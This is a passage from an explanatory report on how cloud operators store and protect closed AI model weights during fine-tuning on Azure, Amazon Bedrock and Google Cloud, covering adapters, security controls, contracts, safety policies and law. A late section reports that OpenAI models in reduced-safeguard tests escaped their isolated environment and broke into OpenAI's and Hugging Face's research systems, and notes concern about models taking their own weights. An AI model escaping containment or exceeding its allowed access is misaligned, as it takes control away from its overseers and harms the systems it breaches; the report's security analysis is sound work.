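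Microsoft, by contrast, announced on its blog in February 2026 that existing customers could keep tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and that it would be "the only provider" from April (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). New customers had until 31 March to start. A May comment in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supports Microsoft's claim, reporting that OpenAI's own service offered only the GPT-4.1 models for supervised tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement tuning.

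Microsoft has separate end dates for training a model and for using the tuned result. The dates for GPT-4.1 in this table come from a schedule that Microsoft published by June 2026:

| Base model | Tuned versions stop at OpenAI | Earliest end of new tuning on Azure | Tuned versions stop on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | End of September 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
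| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

Microsoft's blog gives the first Azure date as 31 September, which doesn't exist. That date is only the earliest possible one, so a customer planning another GPT-4o job should check that Microsoft still accepts such jobs. Microsoft set all the Azure dates before OpenAI announced its January shutdowns, and it could still change those dates.

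On these dates, a tuned GPT-4.1 model would last nine months longer on Azure than at OpenAI. But customers can't simply move their models across. In February, Microsoft advised them to bring their training data to Azure and tune again. They have to pay for a second training run and test the new model from scratch, because it won't behave exactly like the old one.

After that, the customer has no other supplier if Microsoft raises the price or brings forward an end date. For base models close to retirement, Microsoft treats a subscription as an existing customer only if that subscription has already deployed the model. If the same rule applies to tuned models, a checkpoint copied to a new subscription might not run there, even if the same company owns both subscriptions.

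A model's weights can remain in use elsewhere after OpenAI stops selling the model. On the current schedule, Microsoft must keep GPT-4.1's base weights on its machines until October 2027 to serve the tuned versions. Microsoft still has to protect those weights, even though they are worth less to a thief than GPT-6.2's.

The arrangement also affects who can respond to a safety problem. Suppose researchers discover that tuning GPT-4.1 on a set of harmless-looking examples removes its refusals. On its own platform, OpenAI could block the examples or stop all tuning. On Azure, Microsoft would have to act, because it runs the jobs and the safety tests and doesn't show OpenAI the training data. Whether OpenAI could require Microsoft to act depends on terms the companies haven't published. A developer negotiating a similar licence should settle who can order tuning to stop, and when the operator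 must delete the weights of a retired model.

### OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock

When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in early 2026, it still had to keep much of the resulting traffic on Azure. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that day that Azure would host any "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models arising from the deal, meaning requests that the service handles without context from earlier ones. The April amendment lifted that restriction, and AWS announced a limited preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock the next day.

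AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) doesn't promise that customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models, though it could give that impression. It mentions fine-tuning among the Bedrock services that customers already use, but that describes Bedrock in general.

The best evidence suggests that OpenAI's closed models can't be tuned on Amazon's Bedrock. AWS's information page *GPT-5.5* gives that model's launch date as 1 June 2026, and Amazon announced three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, but none of the four was in AWS's table of tunable models on 30 July. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) promoted its work with AWS, highlighting its frontier models, the coding tool Codex, managed agents and specialised cybersecurity models, but not tuning. AWS could have added tuning since July or agreed it privately with particular customers, but OpenAI is closing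 its own tuning service and has no obvious reason to open one on Bedrock.

Customers should check which model an offer covers, because Azure's tuning list also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Anyone can download it and train it elsewhere, so tuning it puts no secret base weights at risk.

Because customers can't tune OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS holds fewer copies of the models' weights, but it still holds the base weights of recent models to serve them.

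## Following a Gemini tuning job on Google Cloud

Google develops Gemini and runs the cloud where customers tune it. The tuning service used to be in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning platform, which Google turned into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026 (Dooskin, 2026, *Securing the Agentic Era*). Google's documentation still uses both names.

### What changes when one company does both jobs

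Tuning never sends Gemini's base weights to another company, though Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs on customers' own premises. If tuning made Gemini unsafe, Google could stop offering it or retire the model without asking anyone, whereas on Azure such decisions depend on Microsoft's unpublished terms with OpenAI.

This applies only to Google's own models. Google Cloud also serves Anthropic's Claude, for which Google is an outside custodian, as AWS is. Customers apparently can't tune Claude on Google Cloud. On 30 October 2026, Google Cloud's table of security controls listed answering requests as the only feature for other companies' closed models.

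AWS promises to keep customers' training data away from Anthropic. Gemini customers don't have that separation, because Google both holds their examples and trains the next Gemini. Google promises not to log customers' data or use it to improve its models without their permission, but someone could break that promise without the data leaving the company.

Customers also depend on Google to isolate them from one another. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found flaws in Vertex AI in 2024 that could have let an attacker copy tuned models. Google is also still at risk from its own employees.

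### From the training file to the adapter

*Adaptation of Large Foundation Models*, a 2023 design paper, is the most detailed public account of the service. It describes the system as of 11 July 2023, about five months before Google released the first Gemini models, and says the details may change. But on 24 November 2026, Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning still referred readers to the paper to learn how the platform trains and serves adapters.

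The customer first puts a file of examples in a storage bucket in its own project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping data, machines and permissions. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. In the job request, the customer specifies the base model, the file's location and the region, and can also set the adapter's size. The job runs under a service account, which is an identity for software. Google supplies this account unless the customer chooses its own.

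In the 2023 design, Google creates a separate "tenant project" for each customer project and runs the training there. The training machines load the frozen base weights and the customer's examples, then train only the adapter.

A project that Google has set aside for one customer therefore holds all of Gemini's base weights in memory during the job. Google has to keep other customers away from the examples and this customer away from the weights. Protecting the weights is easier if the customer supplies only data, but in reinforcement tuning the customer can also write a Python program to score the model's answers. Google runs this program in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, and would need to be sure that a program that escaped couldn't reach the machines holding the weights. A program on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting software, can also score the answers,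 and as on Azure it doesn't receive the weights.

During training, the machines save checkpoints of the adapter to a bucket in the tenant project that Google keeps for that customer. The finished adapter goes into the same bucket. Google deletes temporary checkpoints within 30 days, so some of what the model learned from the customer's data may remain in them for up to a month after a job ends.

The 30-day limit may not cover every checkpoint. Google now lets customers use intermediate checkpoints as separate models, each with its own endpoint (the address to which software sends prompts). Customers who don't want these extra models can export only the last checkpoint.

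Google's staff need a valid business reason to enter the tenant project, and Google logs each request. The paper's examples of valid reasons are helping to debug a problem and dealing with an outage. This rule limits when staff may look at the data but doesn't make it unreadable to them.

It is less clear where the customer's examples end up. The paper says they stay "confined to the user's storage bucket", but it also describes the training machines loading them. Google may have meant only that it kept no lasting copy elsewhere. But in late 2025, Google Cloud said it stores a "transformed dataset", along with the tuned model, in the region where the job runs. A customer with sensitive examples should ask when Google deletes the transformed copy, because deleting the original file may not be enough.

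### How the adapter reaches the shared base model

After training, Google uploads the adapter to a bucket in another project that it runs for the customer, this one belonging to the service that answers requests. It also creates an endpoint in the customer's own project. The base model is already running on machines that many customers share, with its frozen weights in memory. When a prompt arrives:

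1. The service fetches the customer's adapter from the bucket and caches it, which means keeping a temporary copy close at hand so that later requests are faster.
2. It sends the adapter and the prompt to the base model together.
3. The base model uses the adapter for that request only.
4. It returns the answer without changing the base weights or storing the prompt.

Google says that sending the adapter usually adds a negligible delay compared with running a large model.

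Because customers share machines, each customer's privacy depends partly on software that matches each request with the right adapter. A mismatch could give a company answers from a model trained on a competitor's data. Giving each customer its own machines would make this mistake less likely, but Google would have to keep many more copies of the base weights in memory.

Google appears to serve tuned models in much the same way today. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that adapters allow tuning "while reusing the existing serving infrastructure". From Gemini 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price for requests to a tuned model. That pricing fits a shared model better than machines reserved for one customer, though prices are weak evidence of how the system is built.

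Google's overview of tuning describes the result of supervised tuning as a new model that "combines the newly learned parameters with the original model". This could mean that Google stores a merged copy, which would need as much protection as Gemini itself. More likely, Google combines the two only while the model is answering a request.

The current pages cover storage and staff access during training in much less detail, and they don't repeat the promises of a separate tenant project for each customer or deletion within 30 days. The link to the paper suggests Google still stands by the design, but a customer who needs those promises in 2026 should get Google to confirm them in writing.

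### Which Gemini models customers can tune

Google Cloud's October 2026 table listed tuning for four Gemini models: 3.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. In May, it had listed tuning only for the 2.5 models and two older 2.0 models. So Google opened a newer model to tuning in the same year that AWS stopped accepting Claude fine-tuning jobs and OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service.

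The table had no tuning entry for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, or for the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon. As on Azure, customers may have to choose between tuning an older model and writing good instructions for a newer one.

The table may not be complete. It has no tuning entry for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite either, yet Google's page on reinforcement tuning lists that model and 3.5 Flash as the two supported models. Customers who want supervised tuning for 3.1 Flash-Lite should ask Google whether it is available to them.

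Google offers the same three methods as Microsoft: supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning. For supervised tuning in late 2025, customers could choose an adapter size of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also 16 for 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists the same five sizes and limits the training data to text. Google says a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more examples and time. The size is probably the rank in LoRA, the method Google's overview names for reinforcement tuning. If so, the largest setting matches the 168 MB adapter in the first section's illustrative model.

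All of these methods appear to produce adapters. Google can also do full fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both full tuning and LoRA as options for customers tuning open models such as Meta's Llama. Google says it prefers adapters because they cost less. But a full copy of Gemini would also contain secret weights, while Llama's weights are already public.

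Reinforcement tuning runs in only two regions, us-central1 in Iowa and europe-west4 in the Netherlands, and only through a beta version of Google's programming interface. Customers have little recourse if a tuning job is late or fails, because in late 2025 Google excluded supervised tuning from its service-level agreements, which promise a certain level of reliability.

### Which security controls cover tuning

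Google offers four main controls: data residency, customer-managed keys, network perimeters and logs of access by Google staff. Google Cloud says all four are available for the platform's machine-learning features in general, but warns that some don't work with generative AI. A customer needs to check the tuning entry for its model in the more detailed table, which has no such entry for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

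Data residency means that stored data stays in a chosen place. Google Cloud promises in *Where your data lives and is processed* that custom model weights remain in the location the customer selects, but training can happen elsewhere. In late 2025, Google said that it might move the computation to "other US or EU regions" if it needed chips, without the customer noticing. This doesn't rule out sending a European job to the United States. Google's newer page says that a request sent to a particular region stays within the wider area, such as the United States or the European Union. But its table of processing locations has tuning entries only for the three 2.5 models, so a European customer tuning 3.5 Flash should ask Google to confirm that the same limit applies.

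A tuned model may also run outside the location where Google stores it. After a model undergoes reinforcement tuning in the Netherlands, Google serves it from an endpoint that covers the whole European Union. A German company can therefore keep its model inside the EU, but it can't require Google to load the weights into memory only in Germany.

One of Google's sample commands for supervised tuning sets the location to "global", and Google says that its global endpoints may process data anywhere. The command may not work as written, but anyone who copies it should replace "global" with a region first. Microsoft's instructions for Azure have a similar problem.

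Google's documentation is contradictory about whether customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) cover Gemini tuning. Google Cloud's *CMEK* lists the tuning jobs that the keys cover. In October 2026 the list contained image generation and two older language models, BERT and T5, but not Gemini. It also excluded tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Yet Google's instructions for tuning Gemini include an optional field for a key, and Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* requires customers who tune a model a second time to use the same key, which would make little sense if keys had no effect on Gemini.

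The list may be out of date, or the key may protect the stored adapter but not the temporary files on the training machines. A customer can partly test this by disabling the key for a tuned model it doesn't need. Google says the platform then automatically stops serving the model. If the model keeps responding, the key isn't protecting it in the way the customer expects.

If withdrawing the key does stop a running model, Gemini customers get a protection that Bedrock's documentation doesn't promise, because a model already running on Bedrock stays in memory after its key is withdrawn. But the protection on Google Cloud still relies on Google's software to shut the model down. Google says the key doesn't encrypt data in memory, which would include an adapter in use. The customer's key also doesn't protect Gemini's base weights.

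A network perimeter is a boundary around a customer's projects that blocks requests from outside, even those with a valid password. According to the 2023 paper, tuning didn't support perimeters yet. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* now lists the Agent Platform as fully supported, though it doesn't mention tuning separately. A perimeter would help stop someone with an employee's stolen password from using the tuned model from another network, but it isn't designed to stop Google's own staff.

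The fourth control, Access Transparency, gives customers who turn it on a log of what Google's staff do with their content. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Access Transparency in Vertex AI* didn't list model tuning by name among the services covered, and it made an exception for tuning vision models. Google Cloud has since added model tuning to the list, which is fairly good evidence that this control covers Gemini tuning.

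According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the log leaves out access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by Google's standard automated systems. Google says several people must review the code of those systems for security and privacy, but customers can't check the reviews. The log also covers only content that customers have uploaded, so no customer's log would show a Google employee copying Gemini's base weights. Google needs its own records to catch that.

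### What an intruder would get

The advantage of storing only adapters depends on where an intruder gets in. This table compares Google's 2023 design with a service that makes a full private copy of the model for each customer:

| Where the intruder gets in | If the operator stores adapters | If the operator stores full copies |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own bucket | Training examples | Training examples |
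| Bucket the operator keeps for that customer | Adapter and its checkpoints | Complete working models |
| Training machine during a job | Base weights, adapter and examples | Full model and examples |
| Machine that answers requests | Base weights and any adapters in memory | One customer's full model |

The biggest difference is in the second row. With full copies, every customer's bucket would contain nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret, and one badly protected bucket could expose it. With adapters, the same mistake would harm that customer but leave Gemini's base weights safe. The training machines hold the whole base model either way, so adapters don't reduce the risk there.

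A thief who steals only the adapter can't recover the base model, because the adapter records only the change that tuning made. In LoRA's formula, W + BA, the thief can calculate the correction BA from B and A, but not the base weights W, because the same correction could be added to any matrix of the right size. Training fits the adapter to W, so the adapter might contain faint traces of the base weights, but in the illustrative model it is more than 800 times smaller than the base model, far too small to contain it.

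The adapter could still reveal details of Gemini's architecture that Google keeps secret and a competitor might find useful. The dimensions of B and A show how large the base model's matrices are, and the number of pairs could indicate how many layers it has. The adapter would also become much more valuable if someone later stole the base weights, because the thief could combine the two and run the customer's tuned model.

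An intruder with a customer's login may not need to copy anything, because they could send prompts to the tuned model through its endpoint and try to get it to repeat its training examples. Storing adapters doesn't prevent this, so customers still have to limit who can use the endpoint.

Other developers could ask for the same arrangement when they place their weights with an outside cloud operator. The contract could require the operator to store only adapters for customers and to report any merged or full copies it makes. The developer would then have far fewer files to protect, but the machines that train and serve the model would still need protection.

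## Working out who is responsible for protecting the weights

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. AWS says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. If a customer rents a virtual machine, AWS protects the building, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer updates the operating system and decides who can log in. With a managed service such as Bedrock, AWS also takes over the operating system, and the customer looks after its data, its settings and its users' permissions. Microsoft and Google publish similar divisions of responsibility.

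This model covers two parties, the cloud provider and its customer, but tuning a closed AI model involves a third, the developer. The developer fits in only as a customer renting machines for its own use. When Anthropic trains Claude on AWS hardware, for example, Anthropic is the customer and looks after its own software and permissions. Once AWS has a copy of Claude in Bedrock, the customer is whoever tunes Claude, perhaps an insurer. AWS promises the insurer a secure service, but the insurer has little reason to care whether Claude's base weights stay secret. Anthropic, which cares a great deal, has no role in the two-party model.

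The division of responsibility also depends on which product the customer buys. AWS runs Bedrock, but it also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. AWS (2026) states in its service terms of 11 May that Anthropic processes the content of Claude Platform customers outside AWS, "in a location of their choosing". Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two versions of Claude on Google Cloud, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. It also lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that Anthropic operates. A customer who knows only that it uses "Claude on AWS" can't tell who runs the service, and even if Anthropic runs it, another company may own the building that houses it.

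### Dividing up the duties

This table covers cases where a cloud operator holds another company's weights, as with Claude on Bedrock and OpenAI's models on Azure. "Contract" means the answer could be found only in the unpublished agreement between the developer and the cloud operator.

| Duty | Cloud operator | Customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guards the data centres | Guards its own offices and devices | Contract: can it inspect the data centres? |
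| Machines and networks | Secures the machines and software behind the service | Secures its own systems and chooses network settings | Contract: what standard must the operator meet? |
| Base weights in storage | Stores them | Must not try to extract them | Contract: how many copies are there, and where? |
| Base weights in use | Runs the machines that load them | Must not try to extract them | Contract: which staff and programs can reach them? |
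| Tuned weights | Stores them | Decides who can use, copy or delete them | No access on Bedrock |
| Keys | Manages the default keys | Can use its own key for some tuned models | Contract: does it control a key to the base weights? |
| Access permissions | Controls its own staff's access | Controls access by its employees and software | Contract: must it approve access to its weights? |
| Logging | Records activity on its systems | Turns on and reads logs for its own account | Contract: can it see who opened its weights? |
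| Detecting a theft | Watches its machines and networks | Watches for misuse of its account | Contract: does it receive alerts? |
| Telling the others | Tells customers about breaches of their data | Tells Anthropic if an intruder gets into its account (Claude) | Contract: how soon must the operator tell it? |

For Gemini on Google Cloud, the operator and developer columns merge, but Google still has to decide which of its teams has each duty.

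The public terms protect base weights from customers. AWS forbids customers and their users to "extract or derive" model weights, and Microsoft has a similar ban in its Product Terms. Anthropic's customer terms for Claude, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service. None of these rules restricts AWS's or Microsoft's own staff.

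The largest gap is in the duty to report a theft. All three cloud operators promise in their data-processing addenda to tell customers about certain security breaches. AWS's promise covers personal data that the customer has uploaded, while Microsoft's and Google's cover customer data more broadly. A theft of Claude's base weights might not involve any customer's data, in which case AWS could keep the theft from customers without breaking its promise.

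Customers would want to know if the base model's weights were stolen, because someone who already had a stolen adapter could then run it. Anthropic's Bedrock terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but they don't require Anthropic to warn customers about stolen weights.

### Owning and deleting a tuned model

Customers don't clearly own the models they tune. AWS promises them "exclusive use" of a customised model and says that outside developers can't access it. AWS itself may access the model only as necessary to run the service or obey the law or a binding government order. Microsoft also says that a tuned model is available only to the customer whose data produced it. Exclusive use doesn't entitle the customer to a copy of the model.

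The developer has good reason not to give the customer ownership of the tuned model. If that model is a full copy, nearly all of it is the developer's secret work. Under Anthropic's Bedrock terms, the customer owns the answers Claude produces and keeps its rights to what it submits. Neither side otherwise gains rights to the other's intellectual property, so the customer keeps its training examples and Anthropic keeps the base weights. The terms don't settle who owns the changes made by training. An adapter would make that question easier to answer because it stores those changes in a separate file.

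AWS's customer agreement defines "Your Content" to include computational results that customers derive from their data, which arguably covers a tuned model. If it does, AWS has promised not to use the model to compete with the customer's products, and to delete it after the customer closes its account. The service terms don't give a deadline for deleting it, but refer to the technical documentation. A customer with sensitive training data should ask AWS to confirm that a tuned model counts as its content, and how long deletion takes, including from backups.

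Ownership matters more when a customer wants to leave AWS than when another company buys the customer. A customer that leaves can take only the training data. In an acquisition, AWS allows the customer to transfer its account to the new owner under certain conditions, so the buyer could keep using the tuned model without anyone moving the weights.

Customers can delete their tuned models on all three platforms, but the operator can also remove them in some circumstances. AWS can remove content that breaks the law or AWS's terms if the customer doesn't act within two business days of a notice. It can act without notice if, for example, the content is illegal or threatens the service. AWS also warns that it may delete a customer's content when a feature's preview ends, and that the content may not carry over to the finished version. A company therefore shouldn't build a product that depends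 on a model tuned in a preview.

The developer can't delete a customer's tuned model on Bedrock, because it has no access. The developer can make the tuned model useless by retiring the base model, though AWS sets the retirement schedule.

### Paying for a leak

Suppose an attacker broke into a customer's account and used it to extract Claude's base weights. Anthropic could claim that the customer had broken its terms, but those terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that had paid $300,000 in that period would owe at most that amount, which is under 0.4% of the $78 million that RAND cites as the training cost of GPT-4, an old model.

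The cap doesn't apply to the customer's duty to defend Anthropic against third parties' claims over certain kinds of misuse, including attempts to copy the service. A court might also refuse to apply the cap to deliberate theft. But if an ordinary customer is careless, Anthropic could lose far more than it could recover.

A theft through AWS's own systems is more likely to matter, because that is where the weights are. AWS's terms with its customers don't determine what it would owe Anthropic. The two companies may have agreed on a very high liability cap, no cap, or one close to the usual 12 months' fees. The same goes for Microsoft and OpenAI. Money would be a poor remedy anyway, because it can't retrieve a copied file. A developer negotiating such a contract should care at least as much about inspection rights and fast warning of a theft as about the cap.

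If an intruder stole a tuned model from AWS, the customer would face a similar limit on compensation. AWS's standard customer agreement generally caps its liability at 12 months' fees for the service involved. Anthropic's terms set a separate cap and exclude damages for lost data. A company whose training examples are worth much more than its cloud bill would have to negotiate better terms, buy insurance or leave out the most valuable examples.

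Tuning can also reduce the customer's legal protection. AWS promises to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of its own Nova models, without a cap on damages. The promise doesn't apply if the alleged infringement wouldn't have happened without the customer's tuning. Anthropic offers Claude customers a similar defence on Bedrock, but excludes claims that arise from the customer's modifications or data. If a publisher found its text in a tuned model's answers, the customer might therefore have to pay the claim alone.

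AWS has updated its service terms since May, so anyone relying on a particular clause should check the current wording.

### What Anthropic has promised

Each of the three developers publishes a policy on the dangers of its most capable models, including what it will do to prevent weight theft. The policy can't bind the developer's cloud operator, so the developer can only promise to choose, instruct and check the operator properly.

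Anthropic once made such a promise in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. The policy included a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. It required Anthropic to document how these models would meet the same criteria on the machines of a partner, such as AWS or Google, even if the partner used different safeguards. Anthropic didn't have to publish this documentation, so outsiders couldn't easily check whether it was any good.

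The clause probably lasted until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect. Anthropic (2026) describes versions 2.1 and 2.2 as minor updates and mentions no change to the rule on partners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no such clause. Its closest provision requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This review is useful, but without a specific rule about partners' machines, a lot depends on the officer's judgement.

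Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. This arguably carries the old clause forward, since any copy with weaker protection would fall below the standard. But the new policy describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and doesn't mention partners' machines in that promise. Anyone relying on this argument should ask Anthropic whether it agrees.

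In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence from the threats that its ASL-3 standard is meant to stop. It reasoned that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than by stealing it. Critics dispute whether Anthropic meets even this standard, given what staff at its cloud operators might be able to access.

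The AI Safety Level 3 standard came too late to affect Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model that AWS opened to general tuning. Anthropic first released a model under the standard in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If AWS opened a newer and more capable Claude to tuning, the question of who must protect weights on partners' machines would become more pressing.

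In 2024, Anthropic said that for ASL-3 it would require more than one person to authorise access to weights, grant that access only temporarily, and plant fake weight files to catch intruders. Anthropic can apply these controls on systems it runs, but only AWS can apply them on Bedrock, and neither company has said publicly whether AWS does.

Anthropic's current policy calls for security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. That level aims to withstand the routine operations of the most capable state hackers. But Anthropic presents this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but it leaves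 customers and regulators with little to hold Anthropic to on this point.

Under the same recommendations, developers should make a strong argument that theft of their weights wouldn't make a catastrophe much more likely. The argument would have to cover AWS's and Google's copies too, because a stolen model is just as dangerous wherever it came from.

Anthropic could make that argument in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. They must describe the security measures for every publicly deployed model. Anthropic can remove details from the public version to meet contractual obligations to other companies, but it must disclose that it has done so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section called "Model weight security" in an appendix on monitoring Anthropic's internal use of its models. The section is therefore probably more about stopping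 the models themselves from taking the weights than about AWS.

### What OpenAI and Google have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous it is. The April 2025 version has two main levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra needs no step-by-step human direction to find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. Anyone who stole the weights could use Astra for hacking with no one monitoring its use.

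On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, set out work on securing the company's research environments, monitoring models' reasoning and improving alignment. All three would mainly improve safety inside OpenAI.

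OpenAI's framework can't require Microsoft to protect its copy of the later model GPT-6.2 Astra to the Critical standard. The licence might, but the companies haven't published it. A customer who wants to rely on OpenAI's promises for a model on Azure should ask whether those promises apply there and which version of the framework is in force.

OpenAI has proposed a way to fill the gap in the shared-responsibility model. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, inference providers, deployers and users each "to secure the systems they control". Inference providers host and run models, and deployers offer them to end users. Under this rule, Microsoft would have a legal duty to secure the machines that hold OpenAI's models on Azure.

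That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't settle what OpenAI owes the public when it hands over the weights. OpenAI doesn't control Microsoft's machines, so it might argue that a theft from them was entirely Microsoft's responsibility. A better rule would also require developers to check that a custodian can protect the weights before sending them, and to keep checking afterwards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends a level for each dangerous capability, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. For Gemini on Google Cloud, Google both makes the recommendation and runs the machines, so the framework has no separate cloud provider to leave out. Google's job is harder when Gemini runs on customers' own premises, because it has to protect the weights in buildings it doesn't control.

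### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the duty on the model's provider, which is normally its developer. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Anthropic doesn't own the infrastructure that runs Claude on Bedrock, but the natural reading of the Act is that Anthropic must still make sure AWS's machines are secure enough.

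The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed it. Those who sign must decide which kinds of attacker their security should withstand, then protect any weights they haven't released publicly. This includes keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights. Anthropic could hardly keep such a register for Bedrock without detailed information from AWS.

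Microsoft and Amazon signed the code as providers of their own models, which doesn't clearly oblige them to apply it to OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights.

A customer can become a provider by changing a model enough, but ordinary tuning uses far too little computing power to qualify. The European Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer tunes it on 5 million tokens, going through them three times. If each token takes about the same amount of computing in both cases, the customer has used about one millionth of the original amount. To reach the threshold, the customer would have to process about 5 trillion tokens.

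California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering. Each violation of the law can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

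The law doesn't define "unreleased". The term most likely covers the weights of a closed model that customers can use but not download, though a developer could argue that it covers only models not yet on the market. On that reading, the law would do little to protect the copies on Bedrock or Azure.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own security measures, so a framework that doesn't mention partners' machines is hard to enforce against a developer that fails to secure them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the right document to check, because Anthropic says it handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Anyone assessing Anthropic's legal promises should read those documents as well.

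Neither law lets a developer pass on its duty by using a cloud operator. AWS doesn't become the developer of Claude by hosting it. Cloud operators have their own legal duties, though. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, requires them to manage risks to their services and report significant incidents to the authorities, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. But its rules cover cloud services in general and set no specific standard for AI weights.

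The reporting rules also depend on the operator telling the developer. The EU code gives a provider five days from learning of a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, to report it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft injures or kills someone, so a developer could discover a theft and have no duty under that rule to report it.

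Suppose AWS found signs of a theft on 1 March and spent six weeks investigating before it told Anthropic on 12 April. Anthropic's five days under the EU code would probably start on 12 April. By then, the thief could have been running the model for weeks. A developer should therefore insist that the operator report a suspected theft within a day or two, even if the theft is not yet confirmed.

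## Judging the risk from the cloud operator's own access

A quick warning limits the damage from a theft, but a developer also has to judge how likely a theft is. That depends on more than the developer's own security, because the weights are no safer than they are at the least secure company that holds them in readable form.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one weak custodian matters. Suppose Anthropic and two cloud operators each have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and a third operator has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses the weights is about 7.8%. Eliminating Anthropic's own risk would lower that only to 6.9%, while cutting the third operator's risk to 1% would lower it to 3.9%.

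### Who could reach the weights

| Who | What brings them close | What usually stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and administrators of the AI service | They run the accounts and programs that load the weights | Limited permissions, a colleague's approval, logs |
| Data-centre staff | They handle the machines and disks | Disk encryption, locked rooms, cameras |
| The company itself | Its executives direct the engineers and the data-centre staff | Contracts, criminal law, commercial interest |
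| Outsiders who break in | They take over an employee's or a program's permissions | Network defences and monitoring |

An engineer acting alone has to get past controls that colleagues run. An executive who wants a copy of the weights could have those controls changed, so measures against a rogue employee may do little to protect against the company itself. The distinction between outsiders and employees is also less clear than in the table, because an intruder with an administrator's login has that administrator's permissions.

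Tuning creates more places where any of these people might find the weights, because it adds training machines, checkpoints and tuned models to what serving already needs. It also runs more software close to the weights, such as the training program, the job scheduler and the safety tests, and a flaw in any of it could let an intruder in.

Most of the exposure probably still comes from serving. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control. Serving has to spread across rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where the same weights stay in use for millions of requests. A tuning service is less tightly controlled than a developer's private training cluster because it accepts jobs from outsiders, but it can run at far fewer sites than serving does.

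A developer that already lets an operator serve its model therefore adds fairly little risk by allowing tuning, provided the operator stores only adapters.

### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

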